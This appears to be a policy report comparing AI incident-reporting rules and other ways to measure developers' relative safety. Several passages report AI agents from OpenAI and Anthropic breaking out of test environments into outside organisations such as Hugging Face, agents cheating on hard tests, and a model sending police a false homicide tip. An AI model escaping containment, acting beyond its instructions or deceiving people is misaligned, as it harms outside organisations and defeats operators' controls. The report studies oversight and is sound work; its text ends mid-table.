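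The public will see even less. The statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law (Counsel Stack). From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. CalMatters (2025) notes that readers won't learn which models were involved. If the report listed three incidents, readers could not tell whether one developer had all three or three developers had one each. They therefore can't compare developers, and outside engineers can't check whether a fault affects a product they use.

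State officials will see the full reports, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the consequences of a report unclear. The law may also change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

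### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, and LawAI notes that they define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

The bill New York's lawmakers passed in 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly. It covered certain events that gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of controls. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified. The amended act uses California's definition instead, so New York will receive reports sooner than California does, but about the same few events.

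The shorter deadline helps only after a company has discovered the incident. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, but Anthropic took about two months to notice this incident. None of the three state laws limits how long a company can take to discover an incident.

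### The US federal process

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), no federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws apply to some incidents. For example, a company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to disclose it if the test exposed no private data and harmed neither consumers nor investors.

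The White House began building a reporting process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report agents that break out of tests.

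The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the voluntary practices on agent incidents described earlier. According to Hoefer, they define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into acting. The agencies also define a near miss and offer channels for reporting both.

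The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both fit this definition easily, which makes it the most useful of the definitions for finding faults in agents. But this definition would be a poor basis for comparing developers, even if reporting were compulsory, because it depends on the controls each company has set. Suppose one developer forbids its agents to open live websites during tests and another allows it. An agent that opens one and fills in a form could cause a control incident at the first company and none at the second, so the developer with the stricter rules would look less safe.

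*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called FRONTIER that would require incident reports and independent audits and override some state laws.

### China and South Korea

According to Wei and Heim, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These reports can reveal a fault in a model, but they are required only when its output is illegal content, so the rules would not clearly cover an agent that broke into another company. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, which is a looser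 duty than reporting each incident to a regulator.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives reports, and what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, which inform the Commission; no duty to publish |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office; no duty to publish |
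| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | 72 hours | The state, where a new oversight office will issue annual reports |
| US federal practices | Developers that choose to take part | Control incidents and near misses | None in law | NIST, the NSA and CISA |

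The deadlines all run from the point at which the company discovers the incident or its model's role in it. Judged against the two jobs, the regimes come out as follows:

| Regime | Did it cover the Hugging Face breach? | Finding defects | Comparing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No, it covers a different kind of system | Potentially good, because providers must investigate and preserve evidence, but only after harm | No exposure data, and reports go to many national authorities |
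| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | The best of those in force, because reports include a root cause | No exposure data, and companies can read the threshold differently |
| California, SB 53 | Officials said no | Weak, because few events qualify and the form asks for little | Impossible from the published report, which names nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force; same definition as California's | Weak, though faster than California's | No exposure data and very few reports |
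| US federal practices | Yes, by definition | Good if companies take part | Voluntary, and the count depends on each company's own controls |

### What did the filings reveal about the fault?

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from outside the reporting laws. California received no mandatory report, and the EU has not published OpenAI's filing. OpenAI released its own technical report and, as Fischer and Presta note, allowed a third party to investigate. The third party was METR, which evaluates AI models.

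These accounts were enough to show that the test environment had failed and that the agents had attacked a real company. Engineers can act on both findings by cutting off a test's access to the internet and checking whether other models cheat in the same way when a test is hard. The EU filing may also have helped by giving the AI Office an early account on which to base its questions in October. If those questions lead to better containment at OpenAI, the duty to report will have done its job, even though outsiders learned little from it directly.

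### Could the filings rank OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office for one of the three incidents that Euractiv describes. If it had interpreted its reporting duty more broadly, it could have filed three reports without any change in its agents' behaviour.

Counting the incidents is no easier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fischer and Presta, an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations. Anthropic looks worse by 3 to 2 if each breached organisation counts as a separate incident. If an evaluator treats all of Anthropic's breaches as one incident because they came from the same programme of tests, OpenAI looks worse by 2 to 1. Adding RubyGems would change the totals again.

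An evaluator would also need to know how many hours each company's agents had spent in tests from which they could have reached the internet. None of the regimes requires companies to report that figure. Even with it, there would be far too few reports, since detecting even a doubled hazard takes about 68. No breakout had clearly met California's threshold by the end of November 2026, and collecting 68 reports under that threshold would mean dozens of deaths or disasters.

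### GovAI's criticism

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that the current rules fall short even at finding defects. It says they do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from the results. The public has found out about recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The EU received a report on the Hugging Face breach, but its rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons. The voluntary investigations yielded concrete lessons, but GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

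GovAI makes seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Warnings before anyone is hurt |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Incidents like the Hugging Face breach |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Findings that don't depend on what the developer chooses to look into |
| Make it easier to attribute actions to a particular agent | A way for victims and investigators to tell whose agent was responsible |
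| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs that still exist when an investigator asks for them |
| Pilot legal protection for candid early reports | Less reason to delay or conceal |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen, and share the lessons | Repairs at the company concerned and at its rivals |

GovAI's seven recommendations address the current rules' weaknesses in finding defects. California's form, for example, could be an adequate first notice if an independent investigator with access to preserved logs then took over. Better attribution and record-keeping would also give an evaluator more accurate counts. But none of the recommendations would add exposure data, and including near misses would make raw counts even less suitable for ranking. These limits are not a flaw in GovAI's proposal, because it is meant to improve investigations.

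### The case for a narrow threshold

A narrow threshold has advantages. Companies can usually tell whether someone has died, but they could argue for weeks about whether an agent's odd behaviour was a near miss. Too many reports could also overwhelm a small state office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. It also describes a dilemma in which acting too early can lock in ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

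Reports can also be dangerous. A good one explains how an agent got past a safeguard, which could help an attacker. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could also learn from it what a company knew and when. In its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants actionable information to reach the right people in time, which is a narrower aim than sending everything to a regulator.

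These are good reasons to attach heavy penalties only to clear and serious cases, but they don't justify a reporting threshold so high that the law produces no evidence. If agents from three leading developers can break into outside organisations in one year without clearly triggering a report, California's lawmakers will learn little from SB 53 about the risks they wanted it to document. LawAI similarly argues that observing real incidents helps settle disagreements about a fast-changing technology.

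Too many reports are also easier to manage than too few. California could require a one-page confidential notice whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission, and request a full report only when its staff want one. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents would have qualified. A state office could easily read four short notices, and any one of them would have justified asking how the agents got out.

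## Can public databases and proposed schemes rank developers?

Regulators publish few of the reports they receive about chatbots and AI agents, so anyone who wants to compare developers has to rely on databases built from the news. One, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, has published a chart of the developers linked to the most incidents, with OpenAI first and Meta second. The chart shows whose systems appear most often in news stories about harm, but it doesn't measure harm per use. Several groups have proposed better ways to report incidents, but none of their proposals would supply the data for a fair ranking either.

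### How the databases collect cases

The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on the shared accident records that have helped make flying safer. Anyone can submit a news story about a harm or near harm involving an AI system, and contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Editors review each story before adding it and group stories about the same event into a single incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database contained 962 incidents in March 2025, based on 4,743 stories.

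Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that one contributor had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents in the database as of May 2024, and that four named people had submitted nearly half. If the busiest contributor had stopped submitting for a year, the count might have fallen sharply even if AI systems had caused just as much harm.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers, so it doesn't depend on anyone's spare time, but it still finds only what journalists write about. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the monitor searches reputable news outlets, chosen by web traffic, in real time. It also records *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm. In early 2025 the OECD planned to let people submit incidents directly, partly to make the data more representative.

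The MIT tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and classifies them by cause, type of harm and severity, so it has the same gaps. If OpenAI ranks high on both lists, the second ranking is not independent evidence.

### What does a chart of developers measure?

According to an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's chart, OpenAI is linked to 14% and Meta to 10% of the incidents since 2015 that involve one of the ten most frequently reported developers. The repository calls them "alleged" developers in the chart's title because a case can enter the database before anyone has established what caused the harm.

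It is unclear what the percentages are shares of. If all ten developers were named companies, the eight below Meta would have to average about 9.5% each, almost a tie. More likely, "unknown" takes up one of the ten places, since nobody has identified the developer in almost half of the incidents. In that case, OpenAI's share of incidents with a known developer would be well above 14%.

The unknown cases could also change the order. Suppose the chart covered 100 incidents, with 14 linked to OpenAI, 10 to Meta and 48 to nobody. If Meta's systems had played a part in five of those 48 and OpenAI's in none, Meta would lead OpenAI by 15 to 14. Richards and colleagues found that most incidents with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes, and the victim of a fake video usually can't tell which model produced it. Developers could make their systems' output easier to trace, but when Sidhu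 and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 companies, only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing output after release.

Even if someone identified every developer, the chart still wouldn't account for how much people use each developer's systems. OpenAI has 14 incidents and Meta has 10, but OpenAI would have the lower incident rate if people used its systems twice as much as Meta's. Trends have the same problem. Both OpenAI's incidents and the use of its systems rose sharply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

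The ranking also depends on whether it counts incidents by developer, the company that built the system, or by deployer, the company that put it into use. The database lists both. When Agarwal and Nene counted by deployer, Tesla came first with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. OpenAI had 20. Their count dates from May 2024, which may explain part of the difference between the two lists. Neither list adjusts for case mix, even though Tesla's cars can kill people on the road and Facebook's software mostly decides what its users see.

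The tracker's severity ratings don't solve these problems. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, OpenAI's share of incidents with a substantial impact on national security has grown every year since 2021. But national-security impact is a poor guide to harm in general, so this trend doesn't show that OpenAI's incidents are becoming more harmful. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* rated the national-security impact of 75 incidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems. None was rated "severe", although they included fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018. One of the three incidents with the highest rating given was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its cars could do.

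### Press records against mandatory reports

Press-based counts might still show whether a technology is becoming more or less dangerous. This can be checked for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month, over what it counts as 85 months. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a single month.

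The first check was the Pearson correlation between monthly collisions and monthly press incidents, which measures how closely the two series rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. If press coverage were a steady sample of collisions, months with many collisions would also have many press incidents, and the correlation would be high. It was 0.123, which means that one series accounts for about 1.5% (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other.

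Slow reporting doesn't explain the weak result. Allowing two extra months for press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance. If the months are independent, the 95% interval around 0.123 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.33, so a modest relationship is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

The second check used six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A set of rules assigned each month to a phase, based on how many incidents it had and whether the number was rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Two unrelated records would sometimes agree by luck, and given how often each record used each phase, that would happen in 9.7% of months. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond luck:

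κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so this is very poor.

Part of the disagreement was inevitable. The press record was empty in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California's record never entered that phase, because companies reported collisions every month. The two records could therefore agree in at most 39 months, and kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4. But the empty months are a serious failing of the press record, because someone relying on it would have seen no incidents in more than half the months, even though collisions continued.

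Incident counts based on press coverage can be misleading, as Cruise's withdrawal shows. The company suspended operations in October 2023, and its collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the press record rose slightly over the following six months, because the suspension brought more coverage. Although the rise was small enough to be chance, the press record gave no sign that Cruise had taken hundreds of cars off the road.

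### How far does the test go?

The two records would differ somewhat even if journalists covered every collision, because the press record includes Teslas under human supervision, events without a collision, and some incidents outside California. The dates are also inconsistent, since the stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, covers 74 months, not 85. More importantly, the test followed the whole industry over time and did not rank companies. It is good evidence against using press counts in place of mandatory reports, but only indirect evidence about the developer chart.

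The mismatch in coverage also weakens the same study's evidence that incidents per mile declined. The study divides 39 press incidents, some of them from other states, by the 23.4 million test miles in California's mileage reports. It cites the falling rate as a sign that more driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That may be true, but the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274).

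The researchers conclude that experts should interpret the press record, because reading the stories can reveal more than counting them with a formula. To demonstrate this, they set aside the Tesla cases and looked for stories that marked a company's arrival in California or its departure. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal. Two of these matched the boundaries of the period of highest risk in the statistical analysis.

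Reading the stories is a sensible way to use them, but this was a weak test of expert judgement. The researchers read the stories themselves instead of using an independent panel, and they already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the miles driven. They acknowledge that this approach reveals changes in deployment, not in risk. An expert who starts from that assumption can't discover that one company's cars are less safe than another's.

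### What the cases can still teach

Richards and colleagues write that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics of the AI Incident Database. They also accept the criticism that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. They mention one exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk in the first self-driving car crash that killed a pedestrian. But that study could draw on official investigations, which most incidents in the database don't have.

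A single incident report can still be enough to start looking for a defect. One incident in the database concerns a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Anyone who runs a similar chatbot can immediately test it for the same fault.

Richards and colleagues also used the cases to study what companies and governments do after harm occurs. Editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers since 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and deployed drew few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown people prompted the strongest demands for new laws. Organisations that suffered harm seemed to get fuller responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post, though the evidence is tentative.

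These findings come from comparing similar incidents that did and did not get a response. This comparison works better than ranking companies by their incident totals because it doesn't require the database to contain every incident. The patterns may still not hold for harms the press never covered.

### What would better forms ask for?

A company can supply details that a journalist can't, so a good reporting form could fix some of the databases' weaknesses. The template Sidhu and colleagues proposed in 2026 is probably the most useful for an engineer. It requires the model's name and version, the types of harm and the suspected contributing factors. Whoever files the report must mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. An ID number links the first report to later ones, which helps prevent double counting.

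The template has no severity scale, though it has optional fields for economic damage and the number of people affected. It also has no field for exposure, and the number of people affected is no substitute because it leaves out everyone who used the system safely.

The template records when an incident began and when someone detected it, so an evaluator could learn a little about capture from it. A company that usually takes months to notice incidents probably misses some altogether. Automated monitoring alone would miss many. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

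The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. Perset and colleagues began with 88 candidates from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four and added others that supplied essential details. This makes it easier to combine data from different countries, but it favours information that existing systems already collect, and incident databases don't record how much people use a product. The framework is partly meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems. The reports could show which systems have caused harm, but not which cause the most harm relative to how much they are used.

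In *AI Incidents*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) propose components for mandatory reports. The main ones are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover facts unknown when the first report arrives. The agency would help most with finding causes, which often take longer to establish than any filing deadline allows.

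Two other proposals cover the design of a whole reporting system but don't provide a form. Wei and Heim set out seven choices, such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, and what happens afterwards. The first choice is the system's goal, and they offer two options, learning about safety and holding companies accountable. They don't list comparing companies' safety as a goal, so officials who want to do that would have to work out the data requirements themselves.

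In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting *adverse events*, medicine's term for harm after a product is on the market. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would begin with a narrow set of harms, because a broad one might bury the important reports, and officials would expand the set as they learned more. A narrow, clear definition would also help evaluators if it stayed the same. Bommasani and colleagues note that such a system complements randomised trials and large studies but can't replace them.

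| Proposal | Exposure | Version | Severity | Cause | Which job would it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 template | No | Required | Number of people harmed and economic damage, both optional | Suspected causes required | Defect detection |
| The OECD's 29 criteria | None of the eight groups of criteria is about the amount of use | Describes the model, with more emphasis on how people were using it | Yes | Yes, by category | Tracking types of harm, with some help for defect detection |
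| Georgetown's components | Not among the main components | Through technical documents about the model | Yes, including whether the harm can be remedied | Yes, by category | Defect detection, especially if investigators follow up |
| The seven design choices | No | No | Only whether harm occurred | No | Neither directly, but it helps officials to settle on a goal |
| California's adverse-event system | Not part of a report | Left to the system's designers | More serious incidents could require more documents | Left to the system's designers | Early warning of unexpected harm |

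### Why the forms differ

Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's and CSET's forms with the European Commission's and found that they collect different technical details. They attribute these differences to a lack of consensus about what incident reports are for. A report could contain enough information to explain a failure, or only enough to show that someone should investigate. Reports could also reveal patterns, such as a disproportionate share of harm involving models that lack a certain safeguard.

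Finding such patterns requires data on how much each model is used. Suppose 60% of reported incidents involve models without a safeguard. That would be alarming if those models accounted for 10% of use, but if they accounted for 60%, it would give no reason to think the safeguard helps. Officials who hope to learn from reports whether a safeguard helps therefore need to plan, before they write the form, to collect data on use as well as incidents.

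Every developer would have to report on a fixed schedule how much people use its systems, whether or not anything had gone wrong, as California requires for self-driving cars. If only the incident form asked about use, evaluators would have no usage data for developers with no incidents, and the safest company could be missing from the ranking. Someone would also have to define what counts as an opportunity for each kind of harm, as the SORT method does.

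Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use the number of users to decide which developers a law should cover. Although they propose this for a different purpose, it could be a starting point for comparing developers, because a regulator would need user counts even from companies that had reported no incidents. User counts are a crude measure of exposure, but the regulator could ask the same companies for the number of conversations about medicines or suicide at the same time.

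## What else could measure comparative safety?

Comparing developers doesn't require incident reports. Evaluators can examine a random sample of ordinary use, whether or not anyone complained, or give every system the same test. US vaccine safety monitoring already works this way, using voluntary reports to flag possible problems and a separate system built on health records to measure the risk.

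### How fifteen reports stopped a vaccine

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the US after regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one segment of bowel slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but officials asked doctors to watch for the condition and report it.

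The reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts them from anyone. By 2 June 1999 it had received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four for all other vaccines in the preceding eight years. Most of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose and within a week of a dose, and CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* explains that this clustering suggested a causal link. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) reports that the investigation had begun on 27 May, after only nine cases.

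By 7 July there were 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which came out that month, shows how little the count proved. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and in a normal year 51 of every 100,000 infants went to hospital with the condition. In the week after a dose, chance alone would therefore produce about

1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15 cases

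VAERS had 11 reports that fit the same description, slightly fewer than expected by chance. CDC suspected that doctors had failed to report many cases, but it could not tell from the reports how many.

Early data from health records also suggested a higher rate after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. But the 314 came from a single case, and the age-adjusted relative risk had a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. CDC judged that the evidence suggested but did not establish a causal link. On 16 July it recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until better data arrived.

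Two controlled studies then measured the risk:

| | Case-control study | Cohort study |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compare infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and see how many in each group had received the vaccine | Compare rates of the condition in vaccinated and unvaccinated infants |
| Size | 429 cases and 1,763 controls in 19 states | 463,277 children, of whom 56,253 had the vaccine |
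| Risk 3 to 7 days after the first dose, relative to no vaccine | 37 times (95% interval 12.6 to 110.1) | 30 times (8.8 to 104.9) |

The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. In October 1999 the manufacturer recalled it, and the government's advisers withdrew their recommendation.

By the end of that year VAERS held 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August, up from 15 in July, although no infant vaccinated after 16 July had developed the condition. Measured by the number of reports, the danger would have appeared to rise sharply after doctors had stopped giving the vaccine.

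### Health records supply the denominator

*The Vaccine Safety Datalink* (McNeil, Gee and colleagues) explains that VAERS can't produce rates because it doesn't show how many people were vaccinated or what share of adverse events get reported. It also has no unvaccinated group for comparison. CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 to fill these gaps. Participating health-care organisations record their patients' vaccinations, clinic visits and hospital stays, so a child who is vaccinated and stays well counts towards the denominator without anyone filing a report.

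Eleven organisations now supply records to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that these records cover more than 12 million people a year. Every week, researchers check whether particular illnesses are more common after a vaccine than in a comparison group. Checking that often will eventually produce a false alarm by chance, so the researchers developed a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks. They also read patients' charts, because diagnostic codes are reliable for some conditions, such as intussusception, but poor for others, such as narcolepsy.

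The same records can compare two manufacturers. Weintraub, Baggs and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination*, did this for the two vaccines that replaced RotaShield:

| | Rotarix | RotaTeq |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 207,955 | 1,301,810 |
| Cases within a week of a dose | 6 | 8 |
| Cases expected without any effect of the vaccine | 0.72 | 7.11 |
| Observed cases divided by expected | 8.4 | 1.1 |

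RotaTeq had more cases in total, but Rotarix had nearly five times as many per dose. In the direct comparison, Rotarix had 9.4 times the risk of RotaTeq. Fourteen cases were enough for a significant result only because the difference was so large, and the 95% interval still ran from 1.4 to 103.8. A parallel FDA-funded study, *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014), found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq but had too few doses of Rotarix for a firm answer, so it did not settle the ranking. Even with good records, a ranking of two products can remain uncertain when the harm is this rare.

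More reports would not replace these records. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a plan the US health department announced in October 2026 to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. In the CIDRAP opinion piece *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objects that the plan would increase recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. Extra reports might still help investigators notice a new problem.

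### Sampling the logs

For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a health record is the usage log. It records both conversations that went well and those that went badly. It usually doesn't record what the user did next, so sampling logs measures harmful *outputs* rather than actual harm. For example, the log of the father asking Alder for a dose shows that the answer was wrong, but may not show whether he gave his daughter the medicine.

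Suppose a developer draws 100,000 conversations at random from a month's use and finds harmful outputs in 30. The estimated rate is 0.03%, with a 95% Poisson interval of 0.020% to 0.043%. If a rival finds 45 in a sample of the same size, the two systems may still be equally safe, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. If the rival finds 60, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

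Requiring each developer to examine a set number of conversations weakens the incentive to avoid looking for harm. The evaluator can also choose the sample size, but rare harms require large samples, which are expensive to grade. To detect a doubling in the rate of harm from 0.001% to 0.002%, each developer would have to grade about 2.3 million conversations.

The developers would first have to agree on which conversations are eligible, called the *sampling frame*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, use through other companies' products, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. A rival that included some of these would be measuring a different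 population. The developers would also have to agree on a unit. OpenAI counts harmful replies per 100,000 replies, which differs from a rate per conversation because a long conversation contains many replies.

With one frame and one set of definitions, the method can compare versions. These are some of the rates that Williams and colleagues found for the "Thinking" versions of four OpenAI models, per 100,000 replies:

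| Type of disallowed output | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5 has the lowest rates for harassment and hate, and GPT-5.4 has the lowest for the other two categories, so naming the safest model overall requires deciding how to weigh one harm against another. The differences also don't all come from the models, since the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Developers comparing their models should therefore sample the same weeks, preferably many of them.

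They would also need the same definition of a harmful output and the same *grader*, the person or model that applies it. Even then, the grader may make more mistakes on one company's conversations than on the other's. Here two developers have the same number of flagged outputs in 100,000 conversations:

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that the grader flags | 30 | 30 |
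| Harmless outputs among them | 10 | 2 |
| Share of harmful outputs that the grader catches | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated harmful outputs | (30 − 10)/0.8 = 25 | (30 − 2)/0.5 = 56 |

The second developer's system produces more than twice as many harmful outputs. People can find the false alarms by rereading the 30 flagged conversations. The misses are much harder to find because the second developer's grader leaves 28 harmful outputs among nearly 100,000 unflagged ones, so a random check of 1,000 would probably turn up none. A better check is to mix conversations already known to be harmful into the sample and count how many the grader catches, though the grader may do better on planted examples than on real ones.

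### A precedent from social media

Social media companies have published sampled rates of this kind for years. Facebook estimated that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020. YouTube estimated that videos breaking its rules received 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of that year. Because reviewers grade a random sample, the figures include material that no user reported and no filter caught. Mengesha and colleagues list platforms' transparency reports among the sources that can measure harm directly.

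The two figures don't show that Facebook was safer, since one covers hate speech and the other covers every breach of YouTube's rules. Each company also writes its own rules, and could lower its figure by narrowing them. Critics also object that a tiny share of views can still reach many people. At 0.1%, someone who sees 1,000 posts a week will see one hateful post on average. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal survey in which roughly one in eight Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Measuring the share of views would miss those experiences almost entirely. An AI developer should therefore publish both the share of outputs that are harmful and the share of users who encounter one, at least for harms that fall repeatedly on the same people.

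### Privacy and independent access

Few users would want a regulator to hold copies of their chats about suicide or medicines. The Vaccine Safety Datalink faced the same problem with medical records. Until 2001, its member organisations removed names from their files and sent them to CDC, which merged them into one database. Since then, each organisation has kept its files on its own secure server, and CDC's researchers have worked through a shared network. Random numbers replace patients' identities.

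An AI auditor could copy this arrangement. The auditor would write the sampling program, pick the random numbers after the month ended, run the grader on the developer's own computers and take away only the totals. To check the grader, the auditor would still have to read a few hundred conversations with identifying details removed. The developer could cheat by withholding some logs, so the auditor should compare the number of conversations in the sampling frame with billing or server records.

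Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives outsiders some access of this kind by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. It is harder to decide how to treat people who refuse to let a company reuse their chats. Leaving them out respects their choice but may bias the sample, if people with the most sensitive problems are the most likely to refuse.

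### Insurance claims

Insurance claims come from people with a financial reason to make them, so a company can't lower the count simply by monitoring less. Insurers also know how many vehicles they cover and often how far those vehicles drive. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Swiss Re built the benchmark from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

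| | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
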